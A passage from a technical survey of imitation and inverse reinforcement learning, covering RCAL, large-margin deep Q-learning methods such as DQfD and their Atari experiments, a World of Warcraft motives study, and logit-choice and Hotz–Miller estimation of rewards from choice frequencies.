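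Piot and colleagues describe the objective as a perturbed convex one and minimise it anyway, with no guarantee of finding the global minimum. The penalty has a well-defined slope almost everywhere, which is all that boosting needs. In every round, the algorithm trains a classification tree that outputs 1 where a score should rise and −1 where it should fall, using these labels:

- In each recorded expert state, the expert's action gets a label of 1 and its strongest rival gets −1. Both examples have a weight of 1.
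- For each transition in the larger batch with a positive implied reward, the action taken gets −1, with a weight of $\lambda N_E/N_P$. The best action in the next state gets 1, with $\gamma$ times that weight.
- If the implied reward is negative, those last two labels change places.

The algorithm adds a multiple of the tree to the scores and starts the next round. The scores and implied rewards all start at zero, so the first tree is the one the plain classifier would have learned. After that, the labels on consecutive states move value backwards and forwards along the recorded transitions. When an action leads to a better state than its score indicates, its score rises and the next state's best score falls a little.

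The learned scores are on an arbitrary scale. The experiments multiplied the outputs of 30 trees by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so no score could exceed 4 in size. But with their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a true value of 100.

### Motorway driving with and without random data

The researchers first tested RCAL on the motorway simulator from SCIRL's experiments. They varied the length of the five expert trajectories in each data set and averaged the results over 100 data sets for each length. They fixed $\lambda$ at 0.1 and measured the share of the expert's value that a learner lost, averaged over all states. They compared RCAL with SCIRL, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and RCAL's boosted classifier without the penalty.

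With only expert transitions, RCAL did better than the plain boosted classifier, and its results seemed to vary less between data sets. Since a table of scores could have satisfied the objective without using the dynamics, this improvement must come partly from how updates to the trees also change the scores of unrecorded states.

The two methods that infer a reward performed poorly here because of the planning step. Unlike in SCIRL's own driving test, the solver did not have the exact transition probabilities. The researchers gave every method the same records and used least-squares policy iteration (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2003) as the solver. This algorithm estimates the action values of a policy from recorded transitions, switches to the actions with the highest estimates, and repeats.

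Improving a policy in this way requires comparing the expert's action with the alternatives, but an expert's log doesn't record where the alternatives lead. In the motorway task, each of the 729 state features had a separate weight for each of the five actions, so data on one action didn't help estimate the weights for another, and the solver did not converge. The poor results of SCIRL and the relative entropy method are therefore weak evidence about whether the inferred rewards were good.

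In a second test, the researchers added 100 random trajectories of ten steps to every data set. The solver now found good policies, and SCIRL performed about as well as RCAL, although RCAL reached its best level with less expert data. Both did much better than the plain classifier, which could not use the random transitions. The gap between RCAL and the plain classifier is the clearest evidence that the penalty works, since both were boosted classifiers and differed only in the penalty and the random transitions it allowed RCAL to use.

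RCAL needed 30 trees to match SCIRL, which used 3,645 features. Comparing these counts overstates the difference in complexity, because one tree can combine many conditions on the cars' positions and speeds, whereas each SCIRL feature represents a single combination. Still, the result shows that the algorithm can choose the features instead of the designer.

### Random problems with neighbouring states

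For RCAL, Piot and colleagues built a version of their random problems in which each state is a point on a grid with two to five dimensions and up to ten positions in each, for a maximum of 100,000 states. Every action has a randomly chosen destination, and its two to ten possible outcomes lie close to that destination, as they would in a real machine disturbed by noise. A tenth of the states have a reward of 1 and the rest have none.

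The researchers generated 100 such problems and drew 100 sets of expert data for each. The reward-based methods and their solver used bell-shaped features centred on the recorded states.

With expert data alone, RCAL performed best on average, but only slightly better than the plain boosted classifier. Ten trees were enough for a good result. SCIRL and the relative entropy method again did badly, with widely varying results, because the solver worked on small problems but failed on large ones. The researchers also suspect that the bell-shaped features did not suit every problem. When they added 100 random trajectories of ten steps, RCAL did much better than the plain classifier and the reward-based methods, and more than 30 trees could have improved it further.

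These problems have the kind of reward that the penalty assumes, so they could not show what happens when that assumption is wrong. Geist, one of RCAL's inventors, later wrote that it generally did better than both classification and inverse reinforcement learning, including in settings that favoured one or the other. He also noted that RCAL has no theoretical guarantee. The group had, however, proved bounds for SCIRL, the cascaded method and plain classification.

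### Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning as one search

RCAL treats a classifier's scores as if they were optimal action values. The same group's *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* calls scores and action values "curiously reminiscent" of each other, because with either one an agent chooses the action with the highest number. The set-policy framework in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the resemblance exact.

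A set-policy leaves out how often the expert uses each action, but this information isn't needed to tell whether the expert is optimal. A policy is optimal exactly when every action it takes with nonzero probability has the highest $Q^*$ in that state. An expert who chooses randomly between two actions tied for the highest $Q^*$ is therefore as optimal as one who always picks the same one.

Let $\bar\pi(s)$ be the set of actions that the expert uses in state $s$. As Geist sets it out, there are two collections of functions to search:

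$$H = \{\,q : \arg\max_a q(s,a) = \bar\pi(s) \text{ for every } s\,\},$$

$$C = \{\,R : \arg\max_a Q^*_R(s,a) = \bar\pi(s) \text{ for every } s\,\}.$$

Imitation means finding a score function in $H$, which ranks the expert's actions first, while inverse reinforcement learning means finding a reward in $C$, which makes exactly those actions optimal. Each $q$ is the optimal action-value function for its implied reward $R_q$ and for no other reward, so the inverse Bellman equation gives a one-to-one correspondence between $H$ and $C$.

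An exact match is hard to establish from a log. The observer can see that an action belongs to the expert's set, but no finite record proves that another action does not. The relaxed version of the problem asks only for a reward whose optimal actions all lie within the expert's set. If the expert is optimal for its own reward $R_E$, then in every state

$$\text{optimal actions for } R_q \;\subseteq\; \text{expert's actions} \;\subseteq\; \text{optimal actions for } R_E.$$

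An agent that optimises $R_q$ is then also optimal for the expert's true reward, even if the two rewards are very different. To meet the condition, the learner only has to rank one of the expert's actions first in each state.

The chain depends heavily on the expert being optimal. Suppose a driver takes the wrong exit once in a hundred trips. The driver's set of actions then includes both exits, without recording how often the driver took each. An exact solution must give both exits the same value, and a relaxed solution may recommend the wrong one. Discarding the frequencies simplifies the theory, but nothing else in the log distinguishes an occasional mistake from habitual behaviour.

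The equivalence also gives no reason to prefer one solution to another. All four sets of scores in the table above belong to $H$, including those that only mark the expert's choices. Methods narrow the search in different ways. SCIRL allows only scores that come from a reward defined on the chosen features. Geist writes RCAL in a general form, as any classification loss plus any penalty on the complexity of the implied reward, such as the reward's average absolute value.

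In the experiments in *Bridging the Gap*, the set-policy algorithms not only outperformed standard imitation and trajectory matching but also gave more robust solutions.

As Geist points out, RCAL's policy, like that of plain classification, performs poorly when the dynamics change. The observer could extract the implied reward and plan again, but the new policy would only be as good as that reward. In the two-state world, if the effects of the two actions in A are swapped, the reward implied by the best scores is −2/3 for going to B, followed by later reward worth 2/3 after discounting. Staying in A gives zero reward, so the agent is indifferent between the two, whereas under the true reward it would go to B.

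## Large-margin learning with deep Q-networks (2013–2018)

RCAL's boosted trees map a state to one number for each action, and a deep Q-network does the same from raw pixels. Researchers can train such a network on rewards, an expert's choices, or both. The outputs are usually called $Q$ in all three cases, but their meaning depends on the loss.

### Two losses for the same outputs

The forward deep Q-learning loss is the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the target $r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$, where a slowly updated target network computes $Q(s',b)$. The large-margin loss is $\max_{b}[Q(s,b) + l(a_E,b)] - Q(s,a_E)$, where $a_E$ is the expert's action and $l$ is the margin. The table compares the two losses.

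| | Forward deep Q-learning loss | Large-margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data for each example | State, action, reward and next state, from any agent | State and the expert's action |
| Target | A number: the reward plus the discounted best value in the next state | An order: the expert's action first, by at least the margin |
| Scale of the values | Comes from the rewards and the discount factor | Comes from the margin, which the designer picks |
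| Link between states | Each value depends on the values in the next state | None |
| Actions never tried | No direct evidence, so the network's guess stands | At least a margin below the expert's action |
| Typical failure | Guesses that are too high spread to other values | Scores may do no more than mark the expert's choices |

Both losses contain a maximum over actions, but it has opposite effects when an action that never occurs in the data has too high a value. The forward loss takes the maximum over actions in the next state, so the overestimated action raises the target. The large-margin loss takes it over actions in the current state, so training lowers that action's score.

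The two-state world shows how the forward loss fails on an expert's log. The log contains a move from A with reward 0 and a stay in B with reward 1. Suppose the network outputs 10 for moving from B, which the expert never does. The target for staying in B is then $1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$, and the target for moving from A is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. A network with these values has a forward loss of zero, yet an agent that follows it leaves B at once. An agent that can act in the world corrects the error by moving from B and receiving no reward, but an agent trained only on the log has no data on that move to correct it.

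The large-margin loss prevents this error, but its scores can have the wrong scale, as in the earlier example where scores of 1 and 0 fitted the expert perfectly. The loss also treats every recorded action as correct, so if two demonstrators choose differently in the same state, no set of scores can satisfy both margins.

### Expert constraints with known rewards

Since the two losses apply to the same outputs, a program can minimise their sum. Kim, Farahmand and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, did this before deep networks were common in the field. They started from policy iteration, the procedure behind the solver in RCAL's driving test. With $n$ transitions that include rewards and $m$ expert examples, each evaluation of the current policy $\pi$ minimises

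$$\|Q - T^\pi Q\|_n^2 + \lambda J^2(Q) + \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\xi_i$$

subject to

$$Q(s_i,a_i) - \max_{a \ne a_i} Q(s_i,a) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

Here $T^\pi Q$ is the reward plus the discounted value of following $\pi$ from the next state, and $J(Q)$ measures how complicated the function is. Each slack variable $\xi_i$ lets the solution violate one expert constraint in exchange for a penalty. With $\alpha = 0$ the expert's choices have no effect, and as $\alpha$ grows the method approaches plain large-margin classification.

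Kim and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to get past boxes and a couch to a goal about six metres away. The robot learned from one demonstration and about 18 minutes of its own driving, spread over 11 rounds. It first reached the goal after the ninth round, and by the last it took 36.1 seconds on average, compared with 35.9 for the demonstration. A classifier trained on the demonstration kept running into the couch. Least-squares policy iteration, which gave the demonstration no special weight, explored irrelevant parts of the room and also failed. In a simulated braking task, the method still performed well when the expert acted at random half the time, because it could also use rewards to correct the expert's mistakes.

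Chemali and Lazaric, in *Direct Policy Iteration with Demonstrations*, note that the two parts of this objective can conflict. The first part evaluates the current policy, while the constraints favour values that rank the expert's actions first. In the two-state world, an agent that always moves never earns anything, so under its policy moving from A and staying in A are both worth 0. Requiring moving to be worth 1 more makes the evaluation of that policy wrong. Chemali and Lazaric keep the evaluation unchanged and add the expert's examples to the training data for the classifier that learns the next policy. This let them prove a bound on the final policy's loss that is small if either the expert or the policy iteration is good.

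Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*, avoided the conflict in 2014 by aiming directly at $Q^*$. They minimised

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_i + \gamma \max_a Q(s'_i,a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2 + \lambda J_E(Q),$$

where $J_E$ is the large-margin loss on the expert's examples. The first term estimates the Bellman residual, the amount by which $Q$ fails the Bellman optimality equation. If the residual is small everywhere, $Q$ is close to $Q^*$. Piot and colleagues argue that the expert term is compatible with this aim because the expert is nearly optimal. That is true of the order of the actions, but not always of the margin, which can still pull the values away from $Q^*$, as it did in the two-state world.

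The same group published RCAL that year, with an almost identical objective. Setting all the rewards $r_i$ in the formula above to zero and replacing the square with an absolute value turns the first term into RCAL's penalty on the implied reward. RCAL therefore replaces the missing rewards with an assumption that most are zero.

When outcomes are random, the sampled residual is too large on average by $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the best next value. This bias favours functions that vary little from state to state. Piot and colleagues corrected it by averaging over the next states of similar recorded transitions. The correction made no difference on their random decision problems, where both versions performed about as well as the algorithm of Kim and colleagues. Both versions did clearly better than that algorithm on the motorway simulator, but this may be due to their 30 boosted trees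 and not the objective, since the algorithm of Kim and colleagues used a table with 3,645 entries and had too little data to fill it.

All three methods need rewards. One of the published NIPS reviews of *Learning from Limited Demonstrations* points out that the paper does not tackle inverse reinforcement learning, because the agent knows the reward function.

### A classifier that plays Freeway

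Bogdanovic, Markovikj and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Apprenticeship Learning for Playing Video Games*, used a deep Q-network without rewards. They recorded a person playing Freeway, an Atari game in which the player crosses a road full of cars and scores only on reaching the other side. The recording gave 500,000 state-action pairs. Each state was one, two or four greyscale frames of 83 by 83 pixels with the background removed, and the number of frames made little difference.

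They used the architecture of a deep Q-network for behavioural cloning, training it as a classifier to identify the person's action. Their diagram labels the network's three outputs $Q(s,a_1)$, $Q(s,a_2)$ and $Q(s,a_3)$, but training did not use the next state, a discount factor or a Bellman equation, so nothing constrained the outputs to estimate future reward.

On Freeway, the network scored 17, compared with 32 for the human, 11 for a Sarsa agent and 0 for random play. Sarsa is a forward method that learns the action values of the policy it follows, and this agent had access to the game score. Bogdanovic and colleagues attribute the result to Freeway's rare rewards, which make trial-and-error learning hard.

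However, the Sarsa agent was a weak baseline because it used ready-made computer-vision features instead of a deep network. Two years later, in experiments at Google DeepMind, a deep Q-network trained on rewards scored 31.9 on Freeway, while a classifier trained on only 10,239 human transitions scored 22.7. The 2015 result shows that a network can learn to play from pixels and button presses alone, but not that copying is better than learning from the score.

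Bogdanovic and colleagues also computed how strongly each pixel affected the output for the chosen action. The network was most sensitive to cars on the left in the lower half of the road, where cars come from the left, and to cars on the right in the upper half. It mostly ignored distant cars. These maps show what the choice depends on but don't reveal the player's aim, because they would look much the same for a player who wants to cross safely and one who dislikes being near cars.

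### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

The DeepMind experiments come from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017), which Piot and Pietquin co-authored. Its algorithm, DQfD, applies their combination of losses to a deep network. DQfD uses the game's rewards, both in the demonstrations and during play, so it is forward reinforcement learning with help from an expert, not inverse reinforcement learning. It still shows what the large-margin loss contributes to a network that also learns action values from rewards.

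DQfD minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- The one-step forward loss comes in a form called double Q-learning. The current network picks the best next action and the target network supplies its value, which reduces overestimation.
- The ten-step forward loss adds up ten recorded rewards before it turns to an estimated value, with the target $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^9 r_{t+9} + \gamma^{10}\max_a Q(s_{t+10},a)$. This carries rewards back to earlier states faster.
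- The large-margin loss has a margin of 0.8 for every action except the demonstrator's.
- A small penalty on the squared network weights limits overfitting to the demonstrations.

The network first trains on 750,000 batches of demonstrations alone. It then starts to play, stores its own experience alongside the demonstrations and learns from a mixture of both. It never deletes the demonstrations, and the large-margin loss applies only to them.

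Hester and colleagues consider the large-margin term critical in the first phase. A demonstrator tries only a few of the possible actions, so the network's outputs for most actions are guesses without supporting data, and the forward loss propagates the highest of these guesses through the network. In the two-state example, the guess of 10 for moving from B violates the margin, so training lowers it until staying in B has the higher score. The target for staying then depends on the value of staying itself, and the only solution is the true value, 2. The value of moving from A also becomes correct, at 1.

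The untried actions still do not get correct values, because the margin only sets a ceiling 0.8 below the value of the demonstrator's action. The ceiling for moving from B is 1.2, which allows the true value of 0.5. The ceiling for staying in A is 0.2, which is too low, because the true value is also 0.5. DQfD keeps applying the large-margin loss to the demonstrations after the agent starts to play, so even later experience of staying in A can't fully correct this error. The size of the error depends on the units of the reward. Hester and colleagues replaced each reward $r$ with $\operatorname{sign}(r)\log(1+|r|)$, which turns a reward of one point into 0.69, slightly less than the margin.

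### Forty-two Atari games

A person played each of 42 randomly selected games between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with a strong deep Q-network trained without demonstrations and a classifier trained only on the demonstrations.

DQfD scored higher than the network without demonstrations over the first million steps in 41 games, and that network needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the classifier in 39 games and the best human demonstration in 14. The classifier did not match the best demonstration in any game. In 31 games, DQfD was better than the classifier from its first steps of play, which Hester and colleagues attribute to the forward losses helping the network generalise from the demonstrations.

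The long-run results are less one-sided. In each method's best stretch of three million steps, the network without demonstrations had the higher average score in 22 of the 42 games. DQfD's lasting advantage was largest in games where rewards are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 4,638, while the network without demonstrations scored 0.1. In Private Eye DQfD scored 42,457 and the network without demonstrations scored 154, although the classifier scored slightly higher than both, with 43,048.

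The DQfD ablations cover two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert. Without the large-margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss hurt early scores almost as much. Hester and colleagues also compared DQfD with three other ways of using demonstrations. Two put the demonstrations in the replay buffer without a loss on the demonstrator's actions, and both did poorly. The third replaced the large-margin loss with cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, and came closer to DQfD without matching it.

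These results are good evidence that a network learning from a narrow set of recorded data needs training that directly favours the demonstrator's actions. They are weaker evidence for using a large margin to do this, because the researchers chose two games in which DQfD had achieved record scores.

### Weaker players and learned rewards

Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, tried a similar combination on recordings from the public. Visitors to a website, whose skill varied widely, played five games for a total of 45 hours, or about 9.7 million frames. The researchers trained a network on the one-step forward loss and the large-margin loss, using the recorded rewards but no further play.

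When trained on all the recordings, the network scored 125 in Space Invaders, compared with 156 for random play, and 8,823 in Video Pinball, compared with 30,368 for random play. Training on only the top 5% of episodes raised its score from 146 to 545 in Q*bert and from 250 to 418 in Ms. Pac-Man, but it still scored below random play in Space Invaders and Video Pinball.

Kurin and colleagues blame the quality of the demonstrations. The large-margin loss makes this problem worse because it raises the value of a beginner's mistakes above that of every alternative, just as it does for a good player's moves. Other differences from DQfD may have contributed. Kurin and colleagues left out the ten-step loss, which had mattered a great deal in the ablations, and they trained the network without any play that could have corrected its errors.

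A network can also keep both losses when the game's rewards are unavailable, if it gets a reward from another source. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used comparisons between pairs of short clips of play to train a second network to predict reward. DQfD used these predictions in its forward loss. With demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, the agent beat pure imitation in 7 of 9 games. In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons by checking which clip had the higher game score, so the agent still got information about the true reward indirectly.

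The first stage of this training is close to RCAL-style inverse learning. Before any comparisons are available, the reward network outputs small random numbers, so the forward loss pushes the implied reward of each demonstrated step towards roughly zero, while the large-margin loss ranks the demonstrator's actions first. Ibarz and colleagues describe the forward loss at this stage as a regulariser, the role the penalty has in RCAL. The later improvement comes from the comparisons, which supply information about the aim that was missing from the demonstrations.

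### Motives in World of Warcraft

Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, compared their own method with large-margin Q-learning on a much larger set of human records. The data cover more than 70,000 players of the online game World of Warcraft on one server over three years, recorded every ten minutes. The state includes details such as a character's level, class and guild (a lasting group of players), and the action is the zone of the game world that the player goes to next. Players can choose from between a few and more than a hundred zones, depending on their level.

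Wang and colleagues wanted to know how much players care about different things. They took five motives from survey research on online games and wrote a formula for each, so that every recorded step had five rewards. For each motive $i$, they used forward deep Q-learning on the records to estimate $Q_i(s,a)$, the value of an action to a player who cares only about that motive. They then looked for weights $w$ under which the players' actual choices had the highest combined value:

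$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\; \sum_{(s,a)} \xi_{s,a}$$

subject to, for every recorded pair $(s,a)$ and every other available action $a'$,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big[Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a')\big] \ge -\xi_{s,a}, \qquad \xi_{s,a} \ge 0, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i \ge 1.$$

The slack $\xi_{s,a}$ is the amount by which a player's choice falls short of the best alternative. The last condition rules out zero weights. The program needs neither a simulator nor the transition probabilities. For the player community as a whole it gave these weights:

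| Motive | Reward signal | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels, relative to the average | 0.40 |
| Competition | Visits to areas where players fight each other | 0.10 |
| Relationship | Time spent in the present guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to zones that involve teamwork | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Length of the recent session and number of days in a row with a login | 0.12 |

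Wang and colleagues take the first weight to mean that advancement makes up 40% of players' total motivation. That interpretation is too strong, because the signals have different units. If the relationship signal counted days instead of weeks, the weights would generally change even though the players had not changed. The program also has no margin, so if one motive had the same value for every action in each state, putting all the weight on it would reduce the slack to zero.

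The weighted sum only approximates the action values of a player with several motives. SCIRL could add up its components exactly because they all described the expert's policy, whereas each $Q_i$ here describes a player who pursues motive $i$ alone. Suppose an agent in the two-state world has two equally weighted motives, one with a reward of 1 for staying in A and the other with a reward of 1 for staying in B. Staying in A is worth 2 for the first motive and 0.5 for the second, an average of 1.25. But the agent can't both stay in A forever and go to B, and the highest return it can get is 1. To reduce this error in their predictions, Wang and colleagues trained a new Q-network on the combined reward after finding the weights.

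Some comparisons between groups are plausible. Players below level 50 put more weight on advancement than those above it, and the weight on advancement rose around November 2008, when an update raised the maximum level from 70 to 80. Other results follow partly from how the signals are defined. For example, guild members had a higher weight on relationship, but the relationship signal is the time spent in a guild.

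### Predicting the next move

The researchers then tested how often each method predicted the zone that a player went to next.

| Method | Uses the motive signals | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' method | Yes, with fitted weights | 56.5% |
| The same, with random noise added to the weights | Yes | 52.5% |
| Advancement only | Yes, one of the five | 45.9% |
| The same method with a linear function instead of a network | Yes | 29.5% |
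| Large-margin Q-learning | No | 47.2% |
| Classifier | No | 31.0% |

The comparison with large-margin Q-learning is uneven because Wang and colleagues' method had five reward signals that people had designed from knowledge of the game, while the large-margin method had only states and actions. One of these motive signals, advancement, predicted 45.9% of moves on its own, without any fitting to the players' choices. The result supports using good prior knowledge about motives, but it doesn't show that the linear program is a better way to learn from behaviour.

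The gap between large-margin Q-learning and the classifier is also hard to interpret, because the classifier, a support vector machine, uses a margin too. Replacing the network with a linear function almost halved the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' own method, so the choice of model may matter more here than the choice of loss.

There is also a problem with the large-margin loss as the study prints it:

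$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(Q(s,a) - \big(l_{s,a} + \max_{a'} Q(s,a')\big)\Big)^2.$$

The maximum includes the observed action $a$, and the margin is outside the maximum. When the observed action has the highest score, the two $Q$ terms cancel and the loss equals $l_{s,a}^2/2$, however far the other actions' scores are below it. In state A of the two-state world, with a margin of 1, this loss is 0.5 both when the two actions score 0 and when moving scores 1 and staying scores 0. The standard loss is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A network that gives every action the same score therefore minimises the printed loss, although the margin is supposed to exclude that solution.

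This may be a misprint, since the study also gives the forward target a minus sign where its own Bellman equation has a plus. But if the code followed the printed formula, the 47.2% figure is not a test of the standard large-margin loss.

A peer-reviewed version of the study, Wang, Sun and Zheng's *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2019), changed the linear program and reported accuracies of 85.5% for the new method, 59.2% for a large-margin method and 36.0% for imitation. These figures are higher than in the earlier version partly because a prediction now counted as correct if the player took the predicted action within the next five steps. Monte-Carlo learning, a simpler way to estimate action values from recorded rewards, reached 75.1%, so much of the new method's advantage may come from having reward signals at all. The 2019 paper also notes that the method depends on those signals being exact,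 and that an error in one of them can do more damage than in methods that can adjust that signal's weight.

Even with exact signals, the model would have trouble separating what players want from what they can do. Wang and colleagues give the example of players who spend hundreds of hours on solo quests and hardly gain any levels. They may enjoy the quests, or they may not know a faster way to advance. The linear program assumes that players choose the best actions available, so a lack of skill tends to appear in its results as a difference in motives.

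## Reading action values from how often actions are chosen (1993–2024)

Wang and colleagues' linear program and the large-margin loss both treat a recorded choice as the best one available. But a person or animal often makes different choices in the same situation. A commuter who takes one of two roads on three days out of four probably likes it slightly better than the other, and one who has taken it every day for ten years probably likes it much better. An observer who assumes a formula linking values to frequencies can therefore estimate how strong a preference is, as well as which option is preferred.

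The standard formula is logit choice, also known as Boltzmann choice. It makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its action value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(Q(s,b)/\sigma\big)}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets how random the agent's choices are. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, all actions are about equally likely.

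### The size of a preference

Dividing the probability of one action by that of another in the same state cancels the sum. Taking the logarithm then gives the log-ratio identity:

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} = Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

Suppose an agent in state A of the two-state world moves 73% of the time and stays 27%. The logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so with $\sigma=1$, moving is worth about 1 more than staying.

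Under logit choice, the difference in value between two actions is 0.4 if an agent takes the preferred one 60% of the time and 4.6 if the agent does so 99% of the time. The large-margin loss sets the same gap in both cases.

Estimating these differences takes a lot of data, especially for rare actions. If the agent moved on 73 of 100 visits to A, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. If an action occurs once in 100 visits, the estimated difference is 4.6, but one more occurrence would lower it to 3.9 and one fewer would make it infinite. A perfectly consistent expert, which is ideal for a large-margin method, is therefore the worst case for this one. In practice, programs replace a frequency of zero with a small positive number, which then determines the estimated difference.

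The differences are also measured in units of $\sigma$. An agent with twice the rewards and twice the randomness would choose actions with the same frequencies, so most methods set $\sigma$ to 1, as the formulas below do. The identity also does not determine the overall level of the values in each state, so recovering a reward from the differences requires a further assumption.

### Bus engines and the Hotz–Miller inversion

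Economists applied logit choice to sequential decisions well before machine learning researchers did. In 1987, John Rust used it to model when Harold Zurcher, a bus company's maintenance manager, replaced engines. This extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The reward for each action has a part that the observer can model and a part, called a shock, that only the agent sees. The agent always takes the action with the highest total value, and its behaviour looks random only because the observer cannot see the shocks. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then how often the agent chooses each action follows the logit formula exactly.

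Rust's estimator searches for the reward parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For each set of parameters it tries, it solves the whole decision problem and computes the probability of those choices. Repeatedly solving the problem is the bottleneck, as it is in Abbeel and Ng's loop.

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller removed most of that work by starting from how often each action is chosen. They proved that choice probabilities determine the differences between action values, a result now called the Hotz–Miller inversion. *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024) states it as a one-to-one relationship between choice probabilities and value differences. For Gumbel shocks, the inversion is the log-ratio identity. For other distributions, such as the normal, it generally has no simple formula.

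If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the estimator works as follows:

1. Estimate how often the agent takes each action in each state, and how likely each next state is.
2. For every state and first action, compute the expected discounted features if the agent then continues to act at those frequencies.
3. Compute the expected discounted value of the future shocks. This also follows from the frequencies, because the average shock of a chosen action is $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The agent takes a rarely chosen action only when its shock is unusually large.
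4. Find the weights under which the weighted features plus the shock term best predict the choices through the logit formula.

The features in step 2 are the same quantity, $\mu_E(s,a)$, that SCIRL estimated 19 years later. SCIRL passed these features to a large-margin classifier without a shock term, so it could rank the expert's actions but could not use how often the expert chose each one.

In the Hotz–Miller estimator, errors in the estimated choice frequencies carry over into the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a remedy that Aguirregabiria and Mira published in 2002. It uses the fitted reward to compute new choice probabilities, feeds these back into the estimator and repeats. If the process converges, it gives the same estimate as solving the decision problem for every trial reward.

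### The soft value

An agent that follows logit choice now will also follow it later, so the value of a state is no longer the largest action value in it. The largest value gives way to the soft value:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that the soft value is never below the largest action value and exceeds it by at most $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of actions. With two actions that are each worth 0, the soft value is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. In Rust's model, the extra 0.69 is the benefit of seeing both shocks before choosing. Using the soft value in the inverse Bellman equation gives its soft form:

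$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\text{soft}}(s').$$

The table applies it to a logit agent in the two-state world, with $\gamma=0.5$ and a reward of 1 for staying in B.

| State and action | Frequency | Action value | Soft value of next state | Half of that | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 41% | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0 |
| A, move | 59% | 1.23 | 2.46 | 1.23 | 0 |
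| B, stay | 79% | 2.23 | 2.46 | 1.23 | 1 |
| B, move | 21% | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0 |

This agent moves from A only 59% of the time because moving is worth just 0.35 more than staying. In B, staying is worth 1.35 more than leaving, so the agent chooses the better action much more often.

### Bayesian and maximum-likelihood methods

Two papers brought logit choice to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Gergely Neu and Csaba Szepesvári's *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* adjusts a reward until the resulting choice probabilities are close to the expert's. The other paper, by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, uses Bayesian inference. It assigns a prior probability to every possible reward, uses logit choice to calculate how likely the recorded actions are under each, and draws samples from the updated distribution. The samples give a range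 of plausible rewards instead of a single answer, and a program can use that range to decide which demonstration to ask for next. According to Gleave and Toyer, the method is difficult to scale and has worked only in fairly simple environments.

Rawat and Rust report a link between this method and Ng and Russell's linear program. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the program's solution is the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards close to zero. The penalty that Ng and Russell introduced as a heuristic is therefore equivalent to assuming that most states have no reward.

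A simpler option is to look for the single reward that makes the recorded actions most likely. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) describes how to do this by gradient ascent. When the expert takes action $a$, the gradient with respect to the action values is $1-\pi(a\mid s)$ for that action and $-\pi(b\mid s)$ for every other action $b$. This update lowers the value of every alternative in proportion to its probability and settles when the predicted frequencies equal the observed ones, whereas the large-margin update lowers only the strongest alternative and stops once the gap reaches the margin.

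Since the action values depend on the reward through planning, Ratia and colleagues also need to know how $Q^*$ changes when a reward weight changes. For a linear reward, this change is again given by the discounted features that follow each action. In their experiments, maximum likelihood always performed best among the methods they compared. A shortcut that ignored how the policy changes with the reward was much faster and almost as accurate.

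### Maximum entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formula in a different way in 2008 and 2010. They began with Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature expectations. Many policies can satisfy this requirement, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, a choice Gleave and Toyer describe as picking the most uncertain distribution that still fits the data.

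The 2008 version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning maximises the entropy of whole trajectories. When outcomes are random, this favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results, because an unpredictable environment also adds entropy. The 2010 version instead maximises causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The solution is a logit policy with soft values, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the feature-matching constraint. For a linear reward, this policy is also the maximum-likelihood solution.

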